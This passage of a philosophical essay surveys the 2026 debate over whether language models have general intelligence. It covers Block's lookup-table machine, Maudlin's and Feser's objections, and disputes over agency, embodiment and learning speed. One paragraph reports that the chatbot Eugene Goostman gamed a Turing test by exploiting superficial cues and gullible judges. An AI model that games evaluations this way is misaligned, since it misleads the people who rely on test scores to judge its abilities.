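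Landgrebe and Smith think no set of tests could be enough to establish general intelligence, because success on a sample predicts later success only if the later situations resemble it. They give the example of a repeated gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 is 1.05. Yet a typical player, who wins half the time, loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. The average is therefore a poor guide to one player's results over time. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are unpredictable in a similar way, so no mathematical model can capture them. But people also learn from a limited past, and a machine might do a person's tasks without being a model of a person.

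As an example of gaming a test, Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also cite a study of medical models that stayed accurate when important inputs were missing. If a model can answer a question about a scan without the scan, its score is weak evidence of how well it reads scans. Such cases are a serious objection to relying on any single published benchmark, and the later audit of SWE-bench Verified supports that objection, but it is less damaging to the evidence as a whole. Olympiads set new problems every year, and ARC-AGI-3 includes private games, so it is hard to prepare for either by memorising answers.

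The best-known example Quattrociocchi and colleagues give of different processes producing similar outputs is an experiment from 1964. Researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could also sort pictures they hadn't seen before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't show that the pigeons had an abstract concept or could reason flexibly.

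In a newer study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while models tended to give a confident answer.

The critics conclude that similar behaviour alone provides "no insight" into whether a system can judge, correct errors or generalise reliably. Their own example counts against so strong a conclusion, because the researchers found the difference between people and models by looking at more behaviour, in this case how confident each was in difficult cases. We would find out what a pigeon knows in the same way, by giving it new tasks. The study does show that matching final answers can hide a difference that matters to users, such as a model not knowing when to be unsure.

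The economic point is the weakest of the four. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on costs, laws and how quickly firms change their methods, as well as on what models can do. They also cite studies from 2023 for the claim that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but those studies can't show what the models of 2026 could do. Chen and colleagues reply that profitability may result from general intelligence but isn't part of it. Direct tests are more relevant. In one, Epoch AI found that leading models didn't meet its own standard for employees.

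The critics' remarks on mathematics have held up least well. By early 2026 language models had solved some of the open problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing Terence Tao, attributed this to fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and noted that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. A research paper quoted on Leiter Reports supports them, since several of the supposedly new solutions turned out to be in the literature already. But the Navier–Stokes problem is famous, so if OpenAI's proposed solution holds up, lack of attention won't explain it. Critics could still object that the solution recombines known techniques, but that objection would apply to a lot of human mathematics too.

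### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic argument that performance is never enough to establish intelligence. Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every situation they might meet even if only one of them were intelligent.

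He imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. An hour of typing can contain only so many characters, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Programmers store every one in which one side sounds like a sensible person. When a judge types a greeting, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth. It would pass any one-hour Turing test, but it only searches a list, and any cleverness in its answers comes from the people who wrote them.

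The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the same idea against the Nature article in a comment on Daily Nous. He argued that knowing how an output was produced rightly changes what the output is evidence for. A quick look is enough to identify a piece of fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we learned that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit. A good essay is evidence of intelligence when we know that a person wrote it without help, because we have reason to think she did something like what we do when we write. A computer didn't grow up or go to school, and a large team of engineers built it. Maudlin says that taking this into account is a proper use of all the evidence, not bias.

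An obvious reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If a sensible conversation allowed only ten choices for each word, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible conversations of 80 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A system of feasible size can't store a reply to every question, so if it regularly answers new questions well, it must be working out the answers in some way.

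Maudlin considers this true but beside the point. In his view, Block's machine shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, and how large such a system has to be is a separate question. He adds that language models prove it needn't be larger than the universe.

His conceptual point is sound, and it refutes the claim that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table also barely weakens an inference to the best explanation, which only has to be better than explanations that might be true. A table larger than the universe isn't one of them. The serious rivals are smaller, such as memorised answers to common questions combined with shortcuts for the rest, and we can test for these with new questions.

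The argument about fruit is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues because it doesn't depend on an impossible machine. If we know that developers trained a model on human text until it wrote like a person, its human-sounding text is weaker evidence than the same text from an unknown source. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) says that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. He would say only that a model which passes the bar exam behaves "as if" it knows the law. But he concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. This limits his argument, because a working program or a correct proof is more than a sign of ability. His objection is much stronger for a model that seems to console a lonely person.

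If how a model produces its answers matters, researchers can also look inside it. One contributor to Leiter Reports responds to the common complaint that models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen. With data as varied as internet text, it is hard to say what would count as a gap. The contributor also points to "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word in the prompt and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. An induction head can continue a pattern that first appeared in the prompt, so it is more than a table of stored answers, but it is too simple to be much of a mind. The contributor cites evidence both for and against the idea that language models build systematic models of the world, so this kind of research has not yet settled the question.

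### Minds, models and magic tricks

In the comparison at the centre of their article, Chen and colleagues treat a person and a model as black boxes and judge both by their output. Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in a letter to Nature titled *AI and the human mind*, calls this symmetry "fictitious". He argues that our concept of intelligence comes from people, and that we have no other explanation of how they think and talk. For a language model, he says, we do have another explanation, which is that it predicts tokens by statistical optimisation. He would accept that a machine has general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

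He is right that we start from different positions with people and with models. But "it predicts tokens" describes the task a model was trained on and leaves open how the model does it. To predict the last line of a proof, a model might recall the proof or work it out, and both would be token prediction. One of the four researchers, Leon Bergen, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

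Vannacci's condition is also too strict. A computer's program and circuits fully account for whatever it does, so no computer could meet the condition, although he says that AGI is not impossible in principle. If neuroscientists one day explained everything we do in terms of neurons, the condition would also wrongly imply that we were never intelligent.

Feser objects to treating the question as an inference to the best explanation. When the magicians Penn and Teller perform, we don't weigh real magic against trickery, because we know that they use sleight of hand, which can't produce real magic however convincing it looks. Feser argues that computers can't produce real intelligence either, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning.

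The analogy works for magic because magic is, by definition, more than ordinary physical means can achieve. Intelligence isn't defined this way, and Chen and colleagues think it is a "functional property", which depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Feser needs a separate argument that no arrangement of physical parts can grasp meaning, and he refers readers to his book for it. The analogy adds nothing to that argument, because readers have no reason to think computers are like magicians unless they already accept it.

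### Agency, bodies and learning from few examples

Other critics say that general intelligence requires some particular thing that people have and models lack. Chen and colleagues reply in each case that the missing thing is a feature of people, not of intelligence.

On agency, they concede that models don't form goals of their own and usually act only when a user starts a task. They compare a model to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but speaks only when asked. In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that they had stated their conclusion without arguing for it. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively.

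Intelligence doesn't seem to require choosing one's own goals, since a clerk who does only what her employer asks can be highly intelligent. Even Legg and Hutter's definition, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as a standard for AGI, measures how well an agent earns rewards that come from its environment. But a system that couldn't pursue a goal through unexpected obstacles would lack a large part of what we call practical intelligence. People do this constantly, though an oracle never has to. Tests can measure this ability. GPT-4 was poor at it, as its results on GAIA show, and later agents are much better.

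On embodiment, Chen and colleagues say that we would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Conner replied that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious worry is whether a system can respond and adapt to feedback from its surroundings, rather than whether it has a body as such.

Daniel Story and Conner both noticed a shift in the argument here. The article starts by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. The alien is a good example of an intelligent being, but it may be unable to do some of those tasks, such as controlling a body. It would then be intelligent without having general intelligence as the article defines it. Story also found it odd to call the demand for a body "anthropocentric", since that definition is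 based on what people can do.

This is a good objection to how Chen and colleagues defend their conclusion, but they could repair the defence. They could say that general intelligence requires most human cognitive abilities, and that controlling a body either isn't one of them or is only a small part of them. Testing would then have to show whether models have enough of the other abilities.

An example on Leiter Reports shows what such a test might look like. One contributor described how the statistician Gary Smith had asked models to draw a possum and label its parts. The models drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. The contributor took this as a sign that models lack experience of the world. Another thought it was an engineering problem, because developers had trained the image and language parts separately and then joined them.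 If a model trained on both together but without a body could label the possum correctly, the engineering explanation would be right, at least for that failure.

Chen and colleagues accept that models need far more examples to learn than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi answered on Daily Nous that the difference is too large to treat as a matter of speed, and suggested that a baby recognises patterns while a model just absorbs huge amounts of data.

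The chess example works for skill at chess but not for general intelligence. If the two masters took up an unfamiliar game, most of us would expect the quicker learner to be ahead after a month. How fast someone learns is therefore evidence of how well she will do at things she hasn't tried, which is what "general" is supposed to cover. The best defence of the models is that, although training takes an enormous amount of text, a trained model can pick up a new task quickly from its prompt. For instance, worked examples made GPT-4 much better at adding in base 9, though the improvement didn't carry over to the next conversation.

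### What the two sides disagree about

To find out what kind of disagreement this is, we can ask whether succeeding at every new task anyone set it, including long projects in unfamiliar jobs, would be enough to show that a future model had general intelligence.

| | Would success at every new task be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | A good enough test needs no extra rule about how the system works |
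| Chen and colleagues | Yes, and less is enough already | Intelligence depends on what a system does |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Probably, if the model also set its own goals | Most of their criteria concern performance, though they distrust behaviour as evidence |
| Maudlin | Not by itself | It matters whether the system works in a way appropriately similar to ours |
| Vannacci | No, if the known mechanism explains the success | We would have no need to assume intelligence |
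| Feser | No | Computers don't grasp meaning |

Chen and colleagues mostly disagree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues about the evidence, and more tests could bring them closer. They disagree with Maudlin about whether mechanism matters. Studies of how models work could reduce that disagreement if they showed that a model solves problems much as people do, or in a completely different way. No test could settle the dispute with Feser. When a commenter under his essay asked whether he thinks there is anything a person can do that a computer never will, another commenter answered for him that the argument isn't about how well the imitation works. If that is his position, he can accept every result that Chen and colleagues cite and still reject their conclusion.

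Part of the dispute is only about words. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of science-fiction robots. It treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so its answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that even comparing AI with an individual person is a mistake, because human intelligence is mainly social and collective.

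These proposals would remove the part of the disagreement that is only about words, since both sides could agree on which abilities a model has. How the model works would still matter, because someone who knew this could predict its performance on new tasks better than someone who knew only its scores. A model that has passed every test so far by recalling similar examples will probably fail on tasks unlike those examples, while a model with the same scores that has learned more general methods has a better chance.
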